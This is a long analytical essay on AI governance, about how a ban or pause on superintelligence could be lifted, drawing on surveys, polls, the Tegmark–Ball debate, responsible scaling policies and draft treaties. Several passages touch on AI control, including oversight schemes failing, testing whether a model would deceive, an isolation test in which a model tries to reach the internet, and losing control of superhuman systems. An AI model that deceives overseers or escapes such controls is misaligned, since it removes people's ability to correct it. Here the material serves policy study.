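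*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 replies to a survey sent in the summer of 2024 to almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers. Of those who replied, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, 9% thought the risks were greater, and 4% gave neither answer. The 87% would count as consensus under a two-thirds threshold but not under a nine-tenths one. If a regulator left out the 4%, the share would rise to about 91% and meet both thresholds.

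An earlier survey, from 2023, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2% among the 1,321 people who received one version of the question. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

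| What researchers would have to agree on | Share who agree | One half | Two thirds | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks (2024) | 87% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The same, leaving out the 4% | About 91% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is below 10% (2023) | 49% to 62% | Depends on the wording | Fail | Fail |
| The chance of extinction or severe loss of power is below 5% (2023) | 50% at most | Fail | Fail | Fail |

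The choice of question affects the verdict at least as much as the choice of threshold. A regulator could also use an average instead of a share, but then the verdict would depend on which average, since the median of 5% would meet a 10% limit and the mean of 16.2% would not. None of these questions is the one in the statement, and many researchers may have changed their minds since 2024.

Researchers also disagree about whether such questions are worth asking. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions assumed a doomer's perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided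 they are. They instead asked respondents to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. But someone can worry most about jobs and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe, so these answers cannot show that researchers think the risk is low. If the criticism of forecasts is right, it also counts against the statement, because scientists would have to make a forecast to agree that something "will be done safely".

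The choice of experts can determine the result of a vote. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of machine-learning researchers are satisfied that a project is safe, but only 30% of safety specialists are. A panel drawn from both groups would reach two thirds only if safety specialists held no more than about 27% of the seats. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark said he wants independent experts with no financial stake. That requirement would exclude most of the people who have worked on the strongest models.

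An open vote would be easy to sway. If another 1,300 of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited had replied that the risks outweighed the benefits, the 87% would have dropped just below two thirds. Those 1,300 are about 1.4% of the people missing from the final sample. Because a whole industry would depend on the result, companies and campaigners would have strong reasons to find those voters.

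Some experts may also oppose the ban itself. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes a survey of the field in which most respondents either opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until people could fully control it or thought a halt couldn't be enforced. Researchers who never wanted the ban might vote to lift it on weak evidence, while those who campaigned for it might demand more evidence than anyone could supply.

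### What the 64% wanted

The institute released a poll with the statement and compared the 64% of respondents who agreed with it to the 5% who supported the status quo. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as AI that exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, along with examples of what it could do and a note that its development was controversial.

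The 64% combines two groups. About 30% of all respondents thought developers should never build superhuman AI, and the other 34% or so would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Only the second group chose something close to the statement's exit condition. The 5%, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), wanted development "as quickly as possible". Another 11% or so preferred normal business processes, 16% were ambiguous and the rest were unsure. Tegmark includes these last three groups when he claims that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.

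If the 30% who said "never" meant it, at most 70% of the public would support lifting the ban, even if all scientists agreed it was time. That could meet a two-thirds threshold but not a nine-tenths one. Some of the 30% might change their minds if scientists did, but the firm also found that one person in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

The poll covers one country and has the usual weaknesses of a campaign-commissioned survey. Its respondents also supported conflicting policies. People who work in AI liked heavily regulated development best, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development. Ignorance does not seem to explain the opposition, though. Among those who knew most about current AI, 72% wanted proof of safety first or no superhuman AI at all, compared with 49% of those who knew least.

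The alternative offered in a poll affects support for a ban more than the margin of error does, so supporters and opponents of the Sanders bill could both accurately cite the same survey. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards instead of one without AI rules.

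When a government considers lifting a ban, the public would have to choose between keeping it and accepting whatever would replace it. These results suggest that many people who would refuse to return to unregulated development might accept development under strict standards. If so, a government could win consent partly by writing good replacement rules, without waiting for scientists to settle every doubt. But 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, so the replacement rules would probably have to require that demonstration.

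### Polls, legislatures and referendums

A poll is the cheapest way to measure consent and the easiest to repeat. But respondents have no responsibility for the result, and the wording of the question can shift support by 40 points. A fairer test would fix the wording in advance, specify the rules that would replace the ban, and require several pollsters to get the same result over a year or more.

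A legislature can negotiate those replacement rules, and voters can remove members who decide badly. But its decision may differ from public opinion. In the United States Senate, 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill, and if they come from small states, they may represent well under a quarter of the population. They could therefore keep a ban that most Americans wanted to lift. An industry could also spend money on elections to persuade Congress to lift a ban that most people wanted to keep.

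A referendum gives voters a known date, a campaign in which to hear both sides, and a result that politicians find hard to ignore. But voters can only answer yes or no to the question that officials put to them. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, would also have to create a procedure for a national referendum, because its constitution doesn't provide one.

All three measures become harder to satisfy if several publics must consent. If five countries each had an independent 70% chance of voting to lift a ban, the chance that all five would agree is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The votes would probably be correlated, which would raise the figure, but any one electorate could still keep the ban in place for everyone. Requiring only a worldwide majority would remove this veto, but it would lift the ban in some countries against their citizens' wishes.

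### Ball's objections and the replies

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, is the statement's most persistent critic. In the debate with Tegmark, he raised the circularity argument that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence in a confined setting to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that. The group would then have a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one, on the most powerful technology in existence, and Ball fears tyranny more than any other danger from AI.

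Ball had said earlier that he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, and that his worry was the "until proven safe" part. Zvi reports that this surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that the drafters added the exit condition to win over people like Ball. But Ball's position is consistent, because if nobody may ever build a superintelligence, nobody needs permission to build one for testing. If lifting the ban depends on evidence, someone has to be approved to build one, and the statement doesn't specify who. That builder would also supply most of the evidence that everyone else would have to use to judge its work.

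Ball also objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could list such facts for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that a company need only show that the risk is small enough. For example, he said, a nuclear power company must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building.

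That reply rebuts the demand for absolute proof, which Zvi also considers impossible for a superintelligence, but it doesn't supply the number. Tegmark and his students studied a popular plan for controlling superintelligence through a chain of AI overseers and found that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control without new regulation above 90%. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. They were not estimating exactly the same event, but no plausible difference in definitions explains so large a gap. If experts were as far apart as these two, no broad consensus would be possible in either direction.

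Tegmark thinks the bar should be high because the first mistake could leave no chance to recover. He accepts that people could learn from car accidents and add seat belts later, but he groups superintelligence with hydrogen bombs, for which society allows no trial and error. Ball replied that new regulators also carry a burden of proof, because they build today's assumptions into law. His example was American drug trials, which measure average effects in large groups and so are poorly suited to treatments tailored to one patient.

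Tegmark's own drug example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. The true history supports his case better, because an official at the US drug regulator had refused to approve the drug without better evidence, and so very few of the children harmed were American.

Ball and Tegmark agreed more about the risk of giving minorities a veto. Ball imagined a future model that was good for the world but would displace many workers. He expected that the Supreme Court, if asked, would vote unanimously that the model would not take over the world, but a panel of unions and other interested groups might still block it over jobs. Tegmark said he "totally" agreed that this could happen. He added that the signatories had different motives: Admiral Mike Mullen feared a loss of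 control, Bannon and Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders feared for human dignity.

This concession is awkward for a defender of the statement, because requiring "strong public buy-in" gives people with any of these motives a say in keeping the ban. Some defenders would reply that this is the point of consent, and that a public may refuse a technology for reasons other than safety. But then even conclusive evidence of safety may not be enough to lift the ban.

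Ball warned that any legal definition of superintelligence might cover systems that people would want. He expects that by about 2030 a single system may have solved most open problems in mathematics and outperform everyone at coding and legal reasoning, without threatening anyone. Tegmark called vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He has argued that opponents of child labour did not have to define "child" or "labour" before calling for a ban, because they created the political will and experts then wrote the law. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Scott Alexander, like Tegmark, defended statements of shared values that leave the details for later.

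The comparison works well for starting a ban, since a broad public demand can come before a detailed law, but less well for ending one. Campaigners against child labour did not promise to lift the ban once scientists and the public agreed, so nobody had to rule on whether they agreed. If legislators copied the statement's two conditions into law, an official or court would have to decide what "broad" and "strong" mean, under heavy pressure from both sides.

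Zvi argues that a ban would sacrifice little at first. He reads the statement as covering only work with a substantial chance of producing a superintelligence, and notes that its loudest critics don't expect such work for years. By the same reasoning, the sacrifice would grow as developers came closer to building one. The dispute over what the two conditions mean would then become most urgent when the stakes were highest.

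In the debate, Tegmark mostly defended a more specific proposal than the statement, an agency like the American drug regulator. A company would submit measured evidence about one system, and the agency's independent experts would weigh harms against benefits. He would be happy to start with a single rule requiring a company to make a good quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government. Such an agency needs neither a field-wide scientific consensus nor a public vote on each system. Ball remarked in closing that Tegmark had spent little time on the statement itself. Ball still opposed making companies get an agency's permission in advance, but he said he would be open, depending on the details, to working out what guarantees they should give about tests of their models.

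## Can a pause triggered by dangerous capabilities say in advance how it ends?

The agency that Tegmark described would judge each system separately, based on evidence about what it can do. A pause can work similarly, with developers training until a model shows a dangerous ability that the drafters named in advance, then stopping until they have specified safeguards in place. Someone must find a danger to start the pause, but once a model fails a test, the burden of proof shifts and the pause continues until someone shows that the safeguards work.

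### From a failed test to a restart

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a scheme of this kind for the whole industry. In the first of its five steps, developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. A model "fails" if the tests find such a capability.

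The developer of that model then stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research. Because nobody can restrict access to a model that anyone can download, participants would have to keep their frontier models on their own servers. In the third step, the other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.

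In the fourth step, the developer isolates the dangerous model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer through further training and controls such as a staged release. Work resumes in the fifth step, when the model reaches a "safety threshold".

Alaga and Schuett treat this threshold as the counterpart of the one that starts the pause, but they suggest setting it higher, with harder and more varied tests. That seems right, because a developer that retrains a model until it just passes the original test may have improved the score without making the model much safer. They give no figure for either threshold, and they expect that whoever decides whether to resume will need discretion. They also consider interpretability research too slow to be practical during a pause, so the exit relies on tests and controls.

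The exit is least clear for developers that paused only because their model resembled a rival's, since they have no failed test of their own to reverse. Alaga and Schuett say only that these developers should take corresponding safety measures where appropriate, and they leave the definition of a "similar" model to later research.

### Who lets the developers resume?

The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who can hold a developer to it.

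| Version | What binds developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from the public and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
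| Legal requirement | Legislation | A regulator, through fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In the voluntary version, Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed. A contract would keep them paused longer, although a company could still pay the penalty and keep training. A joint vote on when to resume might also break competition law in the United States or Europe, which restricts agreements between rivals. Alaga and Schuett think separate agreements with a third party would probably avoid this problem, but they note that they are not antitrust lawyers.

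They consider the mutual auditor the most promising version for the near term. One auditor would apply the same thresholds to everybody and have less reason than a developer to be lenient. But companies that stand to lose millions or even billions of dollars may not accept one organisation's judgement. If they hire different auditors, a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because the resulting pause would let it catch up. A leading company might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals.

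Alaga and Schuett want the law eventually to require pauses, because only a legal requirement gives a democratic government a say. They recognise that a government might expect its regulator to be lenient with the industry. In that case, political pressure could end the pause before the safeguards were ready.

In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. This is strong support for the principle, but people can agree with that wording and still disagree about every specific threshold.

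### The 2023 case for waiting

During the 2023 debate, supporters of conditional pauses compared them with an unconditional ban on anything stronger than GPT-4. They argued that a pause that starts later gives safety researchers stronger models to study. They said it might also last longer, because clear evidence of danger would make governments and companies more willing to hold back, and that it is easier to agree to, since nobody has to give up anything they already do.

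A pause triggered by dangerous capabilities partly avoids the circularity problem, but the dangerous model already exists when the pause begins. If spies steal it on the first day, no exit condition can undo the theft, so protection against theft has to be in place before the trigger.

*We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, adds that thieves could later make a stolen model more dangerous through post-training improvements. The essay still warns against demanding an immediate pause, because the result might be only a "partial pause" in which some countries stop while researchers move to others, or governments ban large training runs but leave developers free to improve methods and hardware.

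A conditional pause is harder to explain to the public, has more parts that companies can manipulate, and fails if the tests miss the danger. Its supporters responded to the last problem by proposing a low trigger, so that the pause starts well before a model is catastrophic. Critics replied that governments need years to negotiate an agreement, so they cannot wait for a model to fail before they begin.

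### "Pauses done right"

Companies were already writing their own versions of such a pause into responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In an RSP, a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its present safeguards and when it would be too dangerous to go further. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft his company's policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition for ending it, and should campaign to get that condition into these policies and then into law. Anyone without such a condition wants a permanent stop, he wrote, and could pursue even that through thresholds that are practically impossible to meet.

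Hubinger expected developers to rely mostly on capability evaluations at first, because if a model can't seize control from people, nobody has to establish whether it would try. For models that might be able to, he wanted developers to show that they understood how the models worked well enough to rule out deception. No test of that understanding existed, so he asked for policies to include "an explicitly empty hole" for researchers to fill in later. If there was still no test when such models arrived, scaling would stop, and developers would have to move resources into interpretability.

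Under this design, as its own advocate described it, no one could state in advance how the most important pause would end. Leaving the exit condition unspecified was honest, and the default is cautious. But the default protects people only if the developer or the government keeps to it when that means holding back a valuable model.

A commenter with the username aaguirre, presumably Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, objected to saying that a pause ends "once" the right safeguards exist. He argued that the word leads readers to presume the safeguards will exist, when it may turn out that nobody can make the next generation of models safe. He also doubted that a company could judge for itself when to lift a pause, because the same competition that drives it to scale would push it to resume as quickly as possible. He wanted developers to show outside bodies that scaling was safe,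 and not to resume "until or unless" they could. He said that the institute's letter had asked for this. That description fits the letter's passage on well-justified confidence better than its six-month term.

Hubinger would also keep scaling stopped if nobody could pass his final test, and he too wanted governments to take over from voluntary policies. The disagreement is mostly about how confident the policy should sound and how far to rely on companies in the meantime. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, wanted developers to stop building bigger models and work out "whether, when and how to restart" later. The long disputes over whaling and California's reactors show the risk of putting off that decision.

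The AI researcher David Krueger instead questioned whether capability evaluations could reliably trigger a pause. Hubinger had written that careful engineering could make these evaluations reliable. Krueger replied that people often and unpredictably find new ways to draw out a model's abilities, and that a model connected to tools and other software can do far more than the model alone. Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong, but thought such additions mattered little compared with scale. He gave the example of written step-by-step reasoning, which he said did not help much on most tasks.

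That example looks weaker now. Mint's *Explained* quotes OpenAI's Pachocki crediting step-by-step reasoning with "a drastic increase in capabilities". A trigger based on tests without such reasoning would have missed much of what the models could do. Hubinger's better answer was that a developer could keep its largest model in-house, or share it only with partners whose tools the developer could also test.

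### A cyber threshold, worked through

Suppose developers agree to pause if a model can break into a simulated company network and copy its files, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. An auditor gives each new model 20 attempts. The table shows how often this trigger of ten successes would start a pause, and how often a lower trigger of five would, if the attempts are independent. All the figures in this example are invented.

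| Model's true success rate in the test | Chance of a pause if 10 successes trigger it | Chance of a pause if 5 successes trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost zero | 4% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 37% |
| 40% | 24% | 95% |
| 60% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose that a model succeeds 40% of the time with the auditor's tools and 60% with better ones that criminals build a few months later. The model is over the agreed line, but the higher trigger would start a pause only about one time in four. The lower trigger would almost always start one, but it would also do so more than a third of the time for a model with a true rate of 20%, which may be fairly harmless. More attempts would make the measurement more precise, but the auditor's tools would still be worse than the criminals'.

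The model scores nine out of 20, the developers have chosen the lower trigger, and they stop. Their agreement names four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Check that counts towards ending the pause | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | A hired team tries for 60 days to steal the model and fails | A foreign state with more time and money |
| Filters and vetted access | Experts make 300 attempts to obtain a working attack, and none succeeds | A success rate of up to about 1%, or a weakness that attackers share |
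| Isolation during tests | Auditors secretly leave a route to the internet open, and the system blocks it and raises an alarm | Routes that the auditors did not think of |
| A head start for defenders | Makers of widely used software get 90 days to find and repair flaws with the model's help | Old systems that nobody updates |

An auditor could complete all of this in a few months without a theory of alignment, and a developer that fails one check knows what to repair. This is the main advantage over "until proven safe". People can usually agree on whether a hired team stole a model, even if they never agree on whether it is safe.

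The checks are easier because they cover less. Three of the four safeguards concern who can access this model and what they can do with it. The fourth limits what the model could do on its own during tests, but nobody has examined whether it would try. The agreement also doesn't cover biology, persuasion or any other ability its drafters left out. Such an ability would not trigger the pause, and if a different ability did, the pause could end without anyone examining the one left out.

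The auditor's check also doesn't cover the larger models that developers can train once the pause ends. A larger model may get past filters and isolation that contained the smaller one. Alaga and Schuett would start a new pause each time a model fails, so the scheme needs a second cyber threshold above the first, with stronger safeguards, and probably a third. At some level nobody will know which safeguards to specify, and the drafters will again face Hubinger's empty space.

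The design therefore shifts the evidence problem rather than solving it. Drafters can write the exit in advance for a known danger with known countermeasures, provided that the test detects the danger in time. But if a model might act against its developers, the exit still depends on evidence about its behaviour that researchers do not know how to produce.

### What Anthropic promised and then withdrew

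Anthropic's first RSP took effect in September 2023. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the early versions defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic could therefore resume training when it had the missing measures in place.

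Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports with provisions for external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July, keeps the same main headings.

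Both versions include an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that rule, a pause could end because a rival caught up, even if nobody's safeguards had improved. Alexander's "surgical pause" would end for the same reason.

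People who had relied on the old wording were angry. One commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. The word "implicitly" had left Anthropic some room, but the policy was never much of a constraint anyway, because Anthropic could rewrite it.

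The episode supports half of Aguirre's objection. He had expected competition to push companies to end a pause early, and here it led a company to drop its rule for starting one. The episode is weaker evidence about whether companies will pause at all, because nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model without such a rule.

### OpenAI's successive limits

A company can't remove competitive pressure by rewriting its own policy. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should share standards so that the more careful ones would not fall behind. The proposal came a few hours after Amodei published his own proposals for legislation.

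They suggest requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also suggest limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. In Finke's terms, both rules have relaxation conditions but no termination condition. Developers could advance in stages, but the rules set no point at which the limits end.

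The second rule goes beyond the usual demand for alignment. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to lift the limit. In a post quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Tests can inform that decision, but, much like the "public buy-in" in the 2025 statement, it also depends on what kind of future people want.

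For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company chose this because it finds monitoring harder as models become more capable. That is a good reason to check monitorability early, but it also means that the exit may become harder at every step. Free Press Journal notes that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to deteriorate further.

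Pachocki's proposal a week earlier to base the limits partly on perplexity would solve part of Krueger's problem. Testers would only measure how well the model predicts text, so they would not have to guess which dangerous ability comes next or how to draw it out. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but prefers it to compute, because more efficient methods account for much of the recent acceleration.

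Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, according to Mint. Laboratories use different data, which makes scores hard to compare. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build something much stronger. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since any text is partly unpredictable. OpenAI's models have reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76. If the floor is 0.5, improving to 0.70 closes 23% of the remaining distance. If the floor is 0.65, the same improvement closes 55% and is probably a much larger jump in ability. Equal steps on this scale could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

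A perplexity limit also makes it harder to name the safeguards in advance. In the cyber example, the developers learned from the failed test what to protect against. A model that crosses a perplexity limit may have new abilities that nobody has identified, so the developers need a general safeguard such as monitoring, which is much harder to check than a filter against hacking requests.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, points out that the first threshold has no figure yet and that OpenAI has not said what evidence a developer would need to pass it. InfoCom adds that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. Reuters, as relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), reported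 that Pachocki did not say in his essay who would verify his safety milestone. Altman calls the plan "a high-level idea", and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett also said that decisions about resuming would take some judgement, but they listed who might make them.

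## How would draft treaties lift their limits on AI?

A treaty binds governments that do not trust one another, so it has to specify who may raise a limit and what happens if the governments disagree. Researchers have drafted several such treaties for AI since 2023, and the most detailed has fifteen articles. It caps the number of chips anyone may keep outside a monitored building, but its article on duration doesn't specify any finding that would end the ban.

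### A ban without an end date

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. The draft would prohibit every training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 operations.

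An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. Each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that manages the limits. The cap would rise only if the agency proposed a higher number and neither government vetoed it. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote.

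Lowering the cap is only slightly easier. If waiting would be dangerous, the agency's director could change the cap immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If the director cut the cap from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 and China alone objected, it would return to 10^24 after 30 days. If the agency later proposed raising it to 2 × 10^24 and the United States alone objected, it would stay at 10^24. Scher and colleagues consider the need for consensus a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

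The agreement has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest four possible exit conditions, but only in the paper that accompanies the articles, and they say the details are open to debate. The conditions are: an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving relevant problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power, though these would go beyond the agreement's main purpose, which MIRI's *Summary* describes as reducing the risk of human extinction.

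There is a reasonable case for leaving the conditions out of the articles, because a body that can judge safety cases as they arrive may do better than a test drafted years too early. Scher and colleagues also argue that an agreement designed for a long halt still lets leaders choose a shorter one later. But both governments would have to favor a shorter halt at about the same time. A country that was behind when the ban began might keep vetoing a higher cap, even if it thought the technical problem was solved, because its rival would restart with a lead.

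The agency may authorise exceptions above 10^24 operations, subject to the same vetoes, for purposes that include safety evaluations. This clause could make an exit easier to justify, because researchers could get evidence from a single isolated model above the cap. Scher and colleagues list safety evaluations alongside driverless cars and medical technology, and do not present the exception as a way out of the ban.

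The ban could also end without anyone deciding to end it. If better methods keep tripling what developers get from the same computing power every year, a training run of 10^22 operations will match a present run of 10^24 after about 4.2 years. The smaller run takes around a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the agreement would allow outside monitored sites. Those chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI methods as well as large training runs. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that within a few years, building superintelligence could take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

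*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limit. The panel could adjust it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, which would be a measurable reason to lower the limit but not to raise it.

### Twenty years, or one model at a time

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, begins with a phase called Safety. In it, countries create laws and institutions that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, if governments carry them out correctly. In the next phase, Stability, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development.

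The twenty years are a target for how long the barriers should hold, not a date when they expire. Any limit on compute would have difficulty meeting that target. To offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency from better methods, a cap would have to fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion over the twenty years.

Miotti had already drafted a treaty with Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports that the treaty sets a threshold of 10^21 operations and has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review that threshold. Annual meetings would make the parties reconsider the limit but wouldn't give them a reason to change it. The review also covers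 a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others. It would prohibit AI above an "unacceptable" level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", but negotiators would still have to define "adequate".

Scholefield and her co-authors propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. They or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during development, and accredited auditors would check its developer's security and management. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. The pause would cover only that model, and the rest of the industry could keep working.

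Two of the treaty's sentences assign the burden of proof differently. One requires the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. The other starts the pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk. If the institutes received the report from the earlier example, with its risk of 5% to 30%, they could easily be unconvinced that the risk was acceptable and also unconvinced that it was unacceptable. The treaty's list of provisions doesn't settle whether training would continue in that case, and it doesn't state a rule for resuming after a pause. The developer would presumably have to persuade the institutes, perhaps with a safety case showing that the risk was below a stated number. Scholefield and colleagues cite the same American nuclear safety target as Tegmark.

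The institutes might also disagree with one another. The deepest tests need access to a model's internals and sometimes a security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. An American institute would then decide when an American company could resume, and China would have to trust its judgement. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations shared similar functions.

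The table compares the two most explicit treaty proposals with Finke's recommendation for a similar compute cap.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10^24 operations; approval needed above 10^22 | Audits above a threshold that the institutes set; a pause for any model they find too dangerous | A cap on training compute, with no number given |
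| Term | Unlimited | Silent | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Exit condition | None in the article on duration; four suggestions in the paper | Silent; by implication, the institutes change their finding | A new organisation proposes it during the term |
| Decider | The United States and China, by consensus | The safety institutes, with governments enforcing | The parties, or a chosen group of them |
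| Default | The ban continues | Silent; a pause presumably continues | The cap appears to lapse |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters | Silent | Four months' notice |

The middle column has gaps partly because Scholefield and colleagues offer a list of provisions rather than a finished legal text. Negotiators would have to fill in the gaps.

### Grading the exits

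Finke judges possible exit conditions by four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty and precedent. An accurate condition holds only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy its wording or opponents try to block it. A verifiable condition lets every signatory check whether it has been met. A condition preserves sovereignty if a state keeps a plausible way out when its view of the danger changes. A condition has precedent if it has worked in earlier treaties.

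Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that the United States leads China by about seven months, and that governments fear AI roughly as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is reputation. Less frightened governments would care relatively more about the other three criteria.

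Finke's grades for seven types of condition are one author's qualitative judgements. The last two columns of the table, which are not Finke's, convert the grades to scores to test how much depends on his ranking. High counts as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0. The first score is the sum of the four grades. The second is a weighted sum, with weights of 4 for accuracy, 3 for sovereignty, 2 for verifiability and 1 for precedent.

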